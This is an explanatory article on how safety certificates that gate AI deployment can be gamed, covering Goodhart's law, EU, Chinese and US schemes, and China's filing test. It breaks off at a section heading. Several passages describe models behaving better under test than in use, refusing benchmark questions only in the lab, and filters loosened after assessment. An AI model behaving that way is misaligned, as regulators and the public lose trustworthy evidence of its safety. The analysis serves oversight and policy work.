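# Gaming of safety certificates tied to permission to deploy AI

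## What does it mean to game a safety certificate?

A safety certificate is a statement by a tester, an auditor or the developer that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated safety requirement. Some laws and proposals require such a certificate for a permit, which here means any official permission, licence, registration or approval needed to release or use the system. A developer that needs the permit can earn the certificate by making its system safer. Gaming the certificate means raising the chance of getting it without making the system less dangerous. An auditor who wants to keep a client can bring about the same result, as can a model that behaves better under test than in use.

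### From requirement to permit

Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, applies the idea to the Act's own requirements for high-risk AI systems. The maker of the product may carry out the assessment, or an outside body may do it; in the EU, a private organisation that a member state has authorised for the work is a notified body. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for statements by an independent third party and call the maker's own statement a "declaration". Here "certificate" covers both, since either can open the way to a permit. (A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as the developer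 in this scheme, however independent the letterhead looks.)

Suppose a law requires that an AI model give no meaningful help to anyone who wants to build a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that directly, so a regulator or standards body sets a measurable criterion, such as that the model refuses at least 99 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous questions. A laboratory runs an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor may then examine the laboratory's results and the company's records as part of an audit, which is an outside check of a company's claims, controls or test results against a stated standard. Somebody issues a certificate based on this evidence, and an authority grants the permit.

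Different organisations are responsible for different links. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 case for independent certification, describes three layers: regulation sets a legal floor, standards translate that floor into specifications, and certifiers verify against the specifications. ISO itself does not certify anyone, according to its *Conformity assessment* page. Most AI audits have lacked the last link, from certificate to permit. They are typically ad hoc, non-binding and commissioned by the vendor, and they "produce reports, not licenses" (*AI Deployment Authorisation*, 2026). The US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that making certification compulsory before release turns it into licensing.

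Gaming can enter at each of these links. It can start with the requirement, because no legal text settles every case in advance. Krawiec (2003) argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that admirers of cooperative regulation underestimate the importance of what happens after a rule is adopted, when businesses, their lawyers and their compliance staff, who have the most at stake in its meaning, help to fill the gaps. At the next link, a developer with influence over the criterion can favour questions that its model already refuses. At the testing stage, it can prepare the model for the questions without making it less dangerous.

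A certificate's scope is the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and a narrow scope can leave out the risky part. Under the AI Act, the provider states its system's "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the provider describes the use for which others assess the system. The system also keeps changing after the permit is granted. The Act calls changes that matter "substantial modifications", but somebody has to judge whether a given change qualifies, and the developer knows most about the change.

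Several of these moves are cosmetic compliance, which means meeting the wording of a requirement while leaving the risk it targets unchanged. For example, the maker of the hypothetical model complies cosmetically if the model refuses 99 per cent of the dangerous questions but answers the same questions in a slightly different form. Gaming is a broader term that also covers getting a certificate without meeting the wording, as when the model refuses the questions only in the laboratory.

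### Gaming and its lookalikes

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), a paper on how people respond to automated decisions, distinguishes a target variable *Y* (such as an applicant's creditworthiness) from a prediction *Ŷ* (the score). Applicants who respond to the scoring rule have improved if their response raises *Y*, and have gamed the rule if it changes *Ŷ* but not *Y*. For a safety certificate, *Y* is how safe the system is and *Ŷ* is the test result. Identifying gaming therefore requires an estimate of how safe the system would have been without the developer's change, so the test result alone is not enough.

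Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add an exclusion. Somebody who works around a mistake in the test, and so gets a favourable decision that they deserved anyway, is not gaming. They also give four conditions without which disclosing a decision rule cannot seriously increase gaming:

- the measure is a loose enough stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about;
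- the disclosed information concerns features that the applicant can change;
- changing them is worth the cost;
- the change improves the measure without improving the applicant's real eligibility.

They had loan and job applicants in mind, and they are not very worried about the danger, partly because such people cannot change their age or criminal record. This reasoning applies poorly to AI developers, who can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions and choose which version to submit, so the second condition holds almost by default.

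Three other things can put a certificate on an unsafe system, and they call for different remedies.

Honest test error is the most ordinary of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, lists reasons why a high score may not support the conclusion people draw from it. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. The training data may contain test items. The test may also have weak construct validity, meaning that it does not really measure the property it is named for. These problems can all occur without anyone trying to gain anything, and the way to fix them is to build a better test.

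A developer may also meet a badly chosen criterion in good faith. Suppose the dangerous questions in the invented case are all in English, and the developer, believing that they represent the risk, works hard to make the model refuse them. The model still answers them in other languages. On the strict causal definition this counts as gaming, since *Ŷ* went up and *Y* barely moved. The useful distinction is whether the developer knows about the gap, though the paperwork may be identical either way. A developer acting in good faith could tell the regulator exactly what it did and lose nothing by it, and the regulator should respond by rewriting the criterion. A developer that knows about the gap and builds to the criterion anyway is engaging in cosmetic compliance.

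Forgery means inventing test results or presenting a certificate that nobody issued. It requires a false statement, whereas every sentence in a gamed application may be true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, distinguishes errors (unintentional misstatements) from fraud (intentional deception), and warns that audits at the lower two of its four levels of assurance are less likely to detect fraud. Gaming doesn't fit either category well, because it is often deliberate, like fraud, yet an auditor who checks each statement may find nothing false. The line between gaming and fraud can also be unclear. A company that submits one version of a model and releases another under the same name may have gamed the test or defrauded the authority, depending on what it signed.

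### Goodhart's law, and what a permit adds

The general principle is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks: a benchmark is valid only while its score correlates with the ability it was built to detect, and training on its items or reporting only the favourable runs weakens that correlation.

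*Embedded Agency* (2019) cites four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law listed by the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Only one of the four requires an opponent.

- *Regressional*: measure and goal correlate imperfectly, so whoever picks the top scorers picks some who were merely lucky.
- *Extremal*: hard optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old correlation no longer holds.
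- *Causal*: somebody changes the measure directly, and the goal does not follow because the measure never caused it.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims exploits the measure on purpose.

Gaming in the full sense is the adversarial kind. The others can spoil a certificate while everyone behaves well.

Goodhart's law is often stated too strongly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show mathematically that the damage from targeting a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. For a "heavy-tailed" gap, where very large values are not extremely rare, they construct an example of over-optimisation, in which pushing the measure further stops serving the goal. So a safety test becomes a worse test once it is a target, but how much worse has to be determined empirically for each test.

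Tying a certificate to a permit strengthens the incentive to game it. A good score on a public league table brings some reputation, while a permit brings the right to sell at all, and Cofone and Strandburg's condition about cost is easily met when a whole product launch is at stake. A permit is also usually all or nothing. A developer just below the threshold can gain the permit with a slightly higher score, while one just above it gains nothing further from being safer, at least as far as the permit is concerned. Finally, as ISO/IEC note, the requirements for an audit are fixed before the audit begins. Fairness to applicants requires this, but it also gives them a definite target.

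However, tying permission to deploy to a certificate raises the reward for real safety work as much as the reward for gaming, and Cofone and Strandburg cite research in which well-designed decision rules lead people to invest in improvement. Which effect is stronger depends on whether improving or gaming is easier. Making the certificate voluntary would not solve the problem, because buyers may ignore it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) concedes that certification matters only when market and policy conditions give it force, and those same conditions make it worth gaming. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a checklist for safety researchers, accepts that its own scheme has this problem and aims only to make hollow compliance difficult and visible.

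Governments have faced this problem before. *What's measured is what matters*, a study of targets in the English public health service in the 2000s, identifies two assumptions behind them: that part of performance can stand for the whole, and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter. A regulator makes the same assumptions if it ties a permit to a test and checks nothing else.

### One hundred applicants

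Gaming can make a fairly reliable certificate much less reliable. As an invented example, suppose 100 developers each submit one system, and 20 of the systems are unsafe. Without gaming, the test catches 18 of the 20 and never fails a safe system, so it yields 82 certificates, of which 2 (2.4 per cent) are wrong. If the developers of 9 of those 18 systems game the test successfully, it yields 91 certificates, of which 11 (12.1 per cent) are wrong, about five times the original share.

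The authority, though, sees only that the pass rate has risen from 82 to 91 per cent. That rise has other possible explanations.

| What happened (invented figures) | Unsafe systems | Caught | Certificates | Wrong certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test | 20 | 18 | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |
| Half of the 18 game the test | 20 | 9 | 91 | 11 (12.1%) |
| Half of the 18 repair their systems | 11 | 9 | 91 | 2 (2.2%) |
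| Nobody games, but the test is weaker | 20 | 9 | 91 | 11 (12.1%) |

The last three rows have the same pass rate, but in one the scheme is a success, in another the developers have defeated it, and in the other the laboratory needs a better test.

More applicants would not help, because the authority observes only the pass rate, which depends on three unknowns. Let *u* be the share of unsafe systems among the applicants, *d* the share of those that an honest test catches, and *g* the share of the would-be failures that game the test successfully. The pass rate is 1 − *ud*(1 − *g*), and the share of wrong certificates is *u*[1 − *d*(1 − *g*)] divided by that pass rate. If all 18 game the test successfully (*g* = 1), everybody passes and 20 per cent of certificates are wrong. That is the same as the share of unsafe systems among the applicants, so the certificate carries no information. To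 tell the rows apart, somebody has to re-examine the certified systems or wait for one to do damage.

Good results can even be a bad sign. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models an investor who watches a noisy measure of a venture's performance, which the entrepreneur can secretly inflate at a cost. In the model's solution, expected performance often spikes just before the investor pulls out. As both sides become extremely patient, the investor learns nothing useful from the measure. This is a theoretical result about venture capital, and a one-off safety test differs from continuous monitoring, but it is one more reason not to take a run of good numbers as proof that a scheme works.

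### Model, company or deployed system

A certificate can cover a model, a company's procedures, or one deployed system, and a developer would game each differently. So far, "the system" has meant whatever is being tested, which hides this distinction.

A model certificate covers only the trained network. A developer can game it by adjusting how the model behaves under test or by choosing which model to present. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep portfolios that include versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can be right about the flagship and miss something riskier elsewhere in the portfolio. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once a developer builds it into software that carries out long chains of actions.

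A company can game a certificate for its procedures by creating policies, committees and logs that exist mainly for the auditor. The best-known certificate of this type follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that holding it does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the standard concerns management and gives no technical specification for any individual system. A company can earn the certificate honestly and still release an unsafe product. It may then game the certificate by letting customers or officials mistake it for an assessment of the product. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends joint schemes that issue two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product.

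A deployed system is a model plus its instructions, filters, tools and monitoring in a particular setting. A developer could game its certificate by running strict filters during the assessment and relaxing them later, without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call the honest version of this "configuration drift", where an ordinary update to a filter or tool can materially change the risk, so that the audit findings no longer describe what customers are using. They conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. They also concede that the two levels of assurance at which auditors would look for deliberate deception were not yet feasible in January 2026.

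## Where does permission to deploy AI depend on a certificate?

At the end of 2026, few AI laws make release depend on a certificate, whether for the model, the company or the deployed system. Most instead require developers to publish documents or hire an auditor, and punish violations with fines while the model stays on sale. Two enacted schemes come closest to requiring a permit. China requires providers of public generative AI services to assess the security of those services and file them with the authorities. From December 2027, the EU will forbid the sale of high-risk AI systems that have not passed a conformity assessment. No US statute ties the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) to a certificate, although a bill introduced in November would come close to doing so.

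| Scheme and status | What the certificate unlocks | Who issues it | What they check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, filing of generative AI services (in force) | Public launch | The provider assesses, the authorities accept the filing | Security of the service | No lawful public launch |
| EU AI Act, internal control (enacted, from 2 December 2027) | Sale and use of most listed high-risk systems | The developer | Its own management system and technical documentation | No lawful sale; withdrawal, fines |
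| EU AI Act, notified body (enacted, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Sale and use of some biometric systems and regulated products | A notified body | The same material, seen from outside | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted, audits from 1 January 2028) | Nothing; the audit is a duty | An independent auditor | The developer's compliance | Fines for breaking the law |
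| California SB 813 (enacted, from 1 January 2027) | Evidence for the defence in a lawsuit | An auditor | Controls needed to comply with state law | No penalty for having no audit |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (in force, voluntary) | Nothing on paper | The National Security Agency | Cyber capabilities | No sanction in the order |
| White House Accord (pledge) | Nothing | An auditor of the company's choice | The company's internal controls | No sanction |
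| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Nothing; audits and assessments are duties | An auditor; for the largest companies also a federally licensed assessor | The company's own safety framework, and whether it is adequate | Fines; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Release of a powerful model | The National Security Agency | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Release waits for the agency's recommendations, unless it misses its deadline |
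| Anthropic's draft bill (private draft) | Nothing; the review is a duty | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer and its models | The department can ask a judge to halt the model |

### The EU's conformity assessment

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring creditworthiness, or if it is part of a product that needs outside assessment under older EU law, such as a medical device.

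Under Article 43, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) assesses itself for seven of the eight groups of uses in Annex III. In this procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which serves as its certificate, and applies the CE mark. No official has to approve the system before it goes on sale.

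The eighth group is biometrics, where the route depends on technical standards. A provider that has fully applied the official European standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, the provider must use a notified body. That body examines the management system and documentation, can demand further tests, and then issues or refuses a certificate. For medical devices and similar products, the provider follows the procedure in the older law, with the AI requirements added.

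A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for products, and the body can extend it after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whichever assessment route the provider took. For systems that keep learning after sale, however, changes that the provider foresaw and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. If a provider changes such a system every few weeks, a broad list of foreseen changes could delay the next outside assessment by years.

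A provider can skip the assessment if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk despite serving a use listed in Annex III, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgment itself and must document it. General-purpose models also need no certificate before release, though the Act gives their makers separate duties, including evaluations and risk mitigation for the most capable models. A bank's credit-scoring tool may therefore need a conformity assessment even though the far more capable model it is built on does not.

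An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). So there is no record yet of how often notified bodies refuse an AI system under these rules.

### Illinois requires an audit, California licenses auditors

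Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws requiring transparency and reporting, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond both.

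Illinois will require developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only the disclosure and whistleblower rules start then. The audit requirement starts a year later, as does the requirement that large developers write safety frameworks.

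Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the audits examine model risks and mitigations, that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That wording suits accounting better than AI, where most audits have so far been ad hoc.

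Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. The audit is yearly and isn't tied to launch dates, so a developer could release several models between audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which seems right, but the verification doesn't decide whether a model may be released.

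California will require some AI auditors, but not AI developers, to register with the state, and it leaves audits voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, will prohibit anyone not on a state register from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit starting on 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose the registration.

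The second law, SB 813, adds a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, a term used in US laws and bills for private bodies that government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require anyone to undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system in the state. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

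An audit can give a developer a better position in court. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq (2026), the exact meaning is unclear, and courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered much more in return for a certificate. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gave civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. Another, a draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. For a company facing large damages claims, immunity could have been worth nearly as much as a permit, and would have given it a similarly strong reason to get the certificate by whatever means. The enacted wording gives companies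 a much weaker reason to do so.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September then brought the deadline for the designation criteria forward from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The auditor register is now also due in 2027 (Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December), but the ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

### The federal order and its critics

Section 3(c) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bars any reading of the order that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

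The order creates a process before release. Federal agencies build a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model crosses the threshold to become a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The NSA decides only whether a model is covered, and nothing in the order lets it pass or fail a model on safety. Still, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary "in form" and points to the institutions it sets up.

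Critics think that the practice soon left the text behind. In June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser on AI, called the order a de facto regime of involuntary licensing. It cites two events from the weeks after the signing. The administration revoked public access to Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies, apparently at the government's request. The essay's main complaint is that nobody, the administration included, knew what a company had to do to gain approval. Until a standard exists, it argues, officials will answer every request for a general release with a no, and each week of delay uses up the few months in which a new model earns back much of its cost. (The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, which has an obvious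 interest in the question.)

The two events show that the government can keep a model from the public, but they are weaker evidence about the order itself. Section 3(c) withholds the authority to require a permit, so a binding restriction has to rest on some other power, and a request works only if the company agrees. "Licensing in effect" is a fair name for the pressure, but there was no certificate to earn because developers had no published requirement to meet.

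The secrecy was still drawing criticism in October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order does not publicly define a covered model, and that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess models while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Keeping the threshold secret makes it hard for developers to train a model towards it, but also prevents them from showing the public that a model has met it.

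The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The National Law Review points out that the document creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. The accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what they must test or whether anyone will see the results. It does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

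### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan and others, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would define a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds would be more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

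Under section 4(k) of the bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and registration requires no certificate of safety. The bill also requires an annual audit, but permission to deploy does not depend on the resulting certificate. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework, for which the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The penalty for breaking the audit rules would be up to $1 million a day, compared with $10,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement.

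Very large developers would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could carry more risk and still be acceptable. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer had ignored them.

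No assessment has to come out well before a launch. Instead, a bad one can start a process that stops a model, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out:

- An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
- The Secretary may issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, which can restrict development, deployment or internal use.
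- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out at least some of the informal pressure that Hyperdimensional describes. It would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315 as an example of the laws concerned, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents uniform rules across states as one of the bill's purposes.

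The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that one sponsor wanted a committee to take it up in September, but as of 9 September LegiScan listed no action after its referral to committee. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only less strict state laws. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

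Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The thresholds for harm resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary order a model stopped, which the developer may challenge, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington first. The draft is early and private, so its details may change before anyone introduces it.

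Only the American AI Security Act would make the government's assessment of a model a general condition of its release. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026, and MeriTalk reports that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The developer of a covered model would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30.

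The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway. This protects companies from an agency that never answers. But an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined, and a model's release after the deadline would not show that it had passed the review.

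The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Senator Mark Warner's July framework includes a process led by NIST, the federal standards institute, to test and verify models. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists both among many competing proposals.

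California may act sooner. On 16 November, Newsom's administration published recommendations under which licensed independent verification organisations would continuously assess the major developers and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials could order an immediate halt to a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and a court would review the order afterwards. The state could also revoke auditors' licences, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The plan would make California's voluntary audits compulsory, but the shutdown power would apply to models already built, and developers would not need general approval before release. Newsom wants the legislature to pass the plan within 30 days, before he leaves office,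 according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. None of it was law in early December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and legislators were due back on the 7th.

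## What happened when AI companies had to file tests or audits?

Most of these schemes are too new to show how companies respond to them, but three older ones offer some evidence: China's filing test for generative AI services, New York City's audit rule for hiring software, and California's permits for driverless cars. None deals with the catastrophic risks that the American bills target. But under each, a company needed a test, an audit or a truthful report to start or keep using an AI system, and outsiders later learned something about how companies handled the requirement.

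### China's filing test

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out how to carry out the safety assessment that goes into a filing. The figures here are from this 2024 version, which has since been succeeded by the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and SenseTime helped draft the 2024 version, alongside universities and state bodies, so some of the companies that take the test also helped write its criteria.

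The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the image of the state, encouraging separatism, and promoting violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The remaining 14 include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The provider prepares the materials for its own test, in roughly this order:

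1. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, covering the core-values and discrimination risks.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.
4. It draws random samples from these banks and from its training data, and measures the results.
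5. It marks each provision of the standard as met, not met or not applicable, and submits the report with its filing.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions for each of three checks (by hand, by keyword, by classifier) | At least 90% free of the listed risks in each check |
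| Answers to questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Answers to questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row blocks the crudest way of passing, which is to make the model refuse everything remotely sensitive.

The standard recommends but does not require the 10,000 keywords and the 2,000 general questions, so a provider that ignores them can still report that it fully meets the requirements. The pass rates are mandatory, but they count all failures equally. Up to 100 of 1,000 answers may contain a listed risk, whether they promote terrorism or infringe a copyright. A provider that misses a threshold can also report that it "partially" meets the requirements and attach a plan for meeting the rest.

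The larger weakness is that the provider controls nearly every step. It writes the questions, draws the sample and judges the answers, or hires an outside firm to do so. The standard does not limit how many samples a provider may draw before it reports one. When the provider does the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. Officials then know whom to blame if the report is false, but a provider can follow the procedure fully and still set itself an easy test.

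### Filing services and later updates

A small company can pay somebody to prepare the filing. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer claimed to represent a student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's models, and messaged sellers on the shopping site Taobao. The sellers quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full generative AI filing. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days while the client worked on the model. That seller said the authorities would then need about four months, and offered a full refund if they rejected the filing. Other sellers offered to keep revising the documents until they satisfied the reviewers.

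A seller on these terms is paid once the authorities accept the filing, regardless of what the model does afterwards. The client also has strong reasons to want acceptance, because a failed application can delay a launch by up to a year and many local governments reserve subsidies, some worth millions of yuan, for companies that have filed.

None of this shows that anyone filed false results. The sellers' claims were advertising, and it is ordinary for a company to pay a specialist to prepare a file that can exceed 500 pages. ChinaTalk also describes larger firms that do more than paperwork. For example, the developer Zhipu AI has said it uses NetEase's services to look for dangerous capabilities before release.

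A clearer problem arises after acceptance. The standard requires only that a provider have a mechanism for repeating the assessment in-house after an important update to its model. It doesn't define "important" or require the provider to send anyone the new result. An entry in the public register is therefore much weaker evidence about the version customers are using a year later than about the version the company filed.

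The companies' own publications do little to fill that gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. It found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure. The nine developers released an average of about 95 models each, but DeepSeek, one of the nine, had three entries among the more than 6,000 in the register when ChinaTalk looked. However, a model that a company only publishes for download is not a service and may not need to be filed.

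The SemiAnalysis count measures only what outsiders can see. Developers may have run many more tests in private, and those that filed a service should have given the authorities a report. The count also starts about three years before the TC260 standard, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

### Is it gaming to train a model to refuse?

A provider that trains its model to refuse the kinds of questions in its bank could argue that it is doing what the regulator wants. The standard supports this argument because, under it, providers should make the safety of the output one of the main criteria in training and correct problems found later with further training. If the authorities want a chatbot that will not explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, then a model that has learned not to explain it has improved in their view. Under the causal definition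 of gaming, the training has improved the target as well as the score.

The argument holds if the model has learned to avoid the subject, but not if it has only learned to recognise the questions in the bank and will answer a rephrased version. The provider's own score cannot show which has happened, because the provider both writes the questions and trains the model, and the standard does not forbid training on the questions. Officials could find out by testing the model with new questions. The standard is meant to be their reference for judging a service, but it does not require them to run any test.

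A test can have a bad target without being gamed, a distinction that people who dislike the regulator's aims may miss if they call the exercise cosmetic. The test is largely about political content. The standard recommends at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination, and ChinaTalk describes the regulators' main worry as models producing the wrong statements about subjects like Taiwan. The standard also requires providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions, samples or pass rates for them. A developer can therefore pass honestly with a model that nobody has tested for help with weapons. A foreign customer who took the filing as evidence about that danger would be misreading it, but the developer would not have gamed the test.

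### New York City's hiring software

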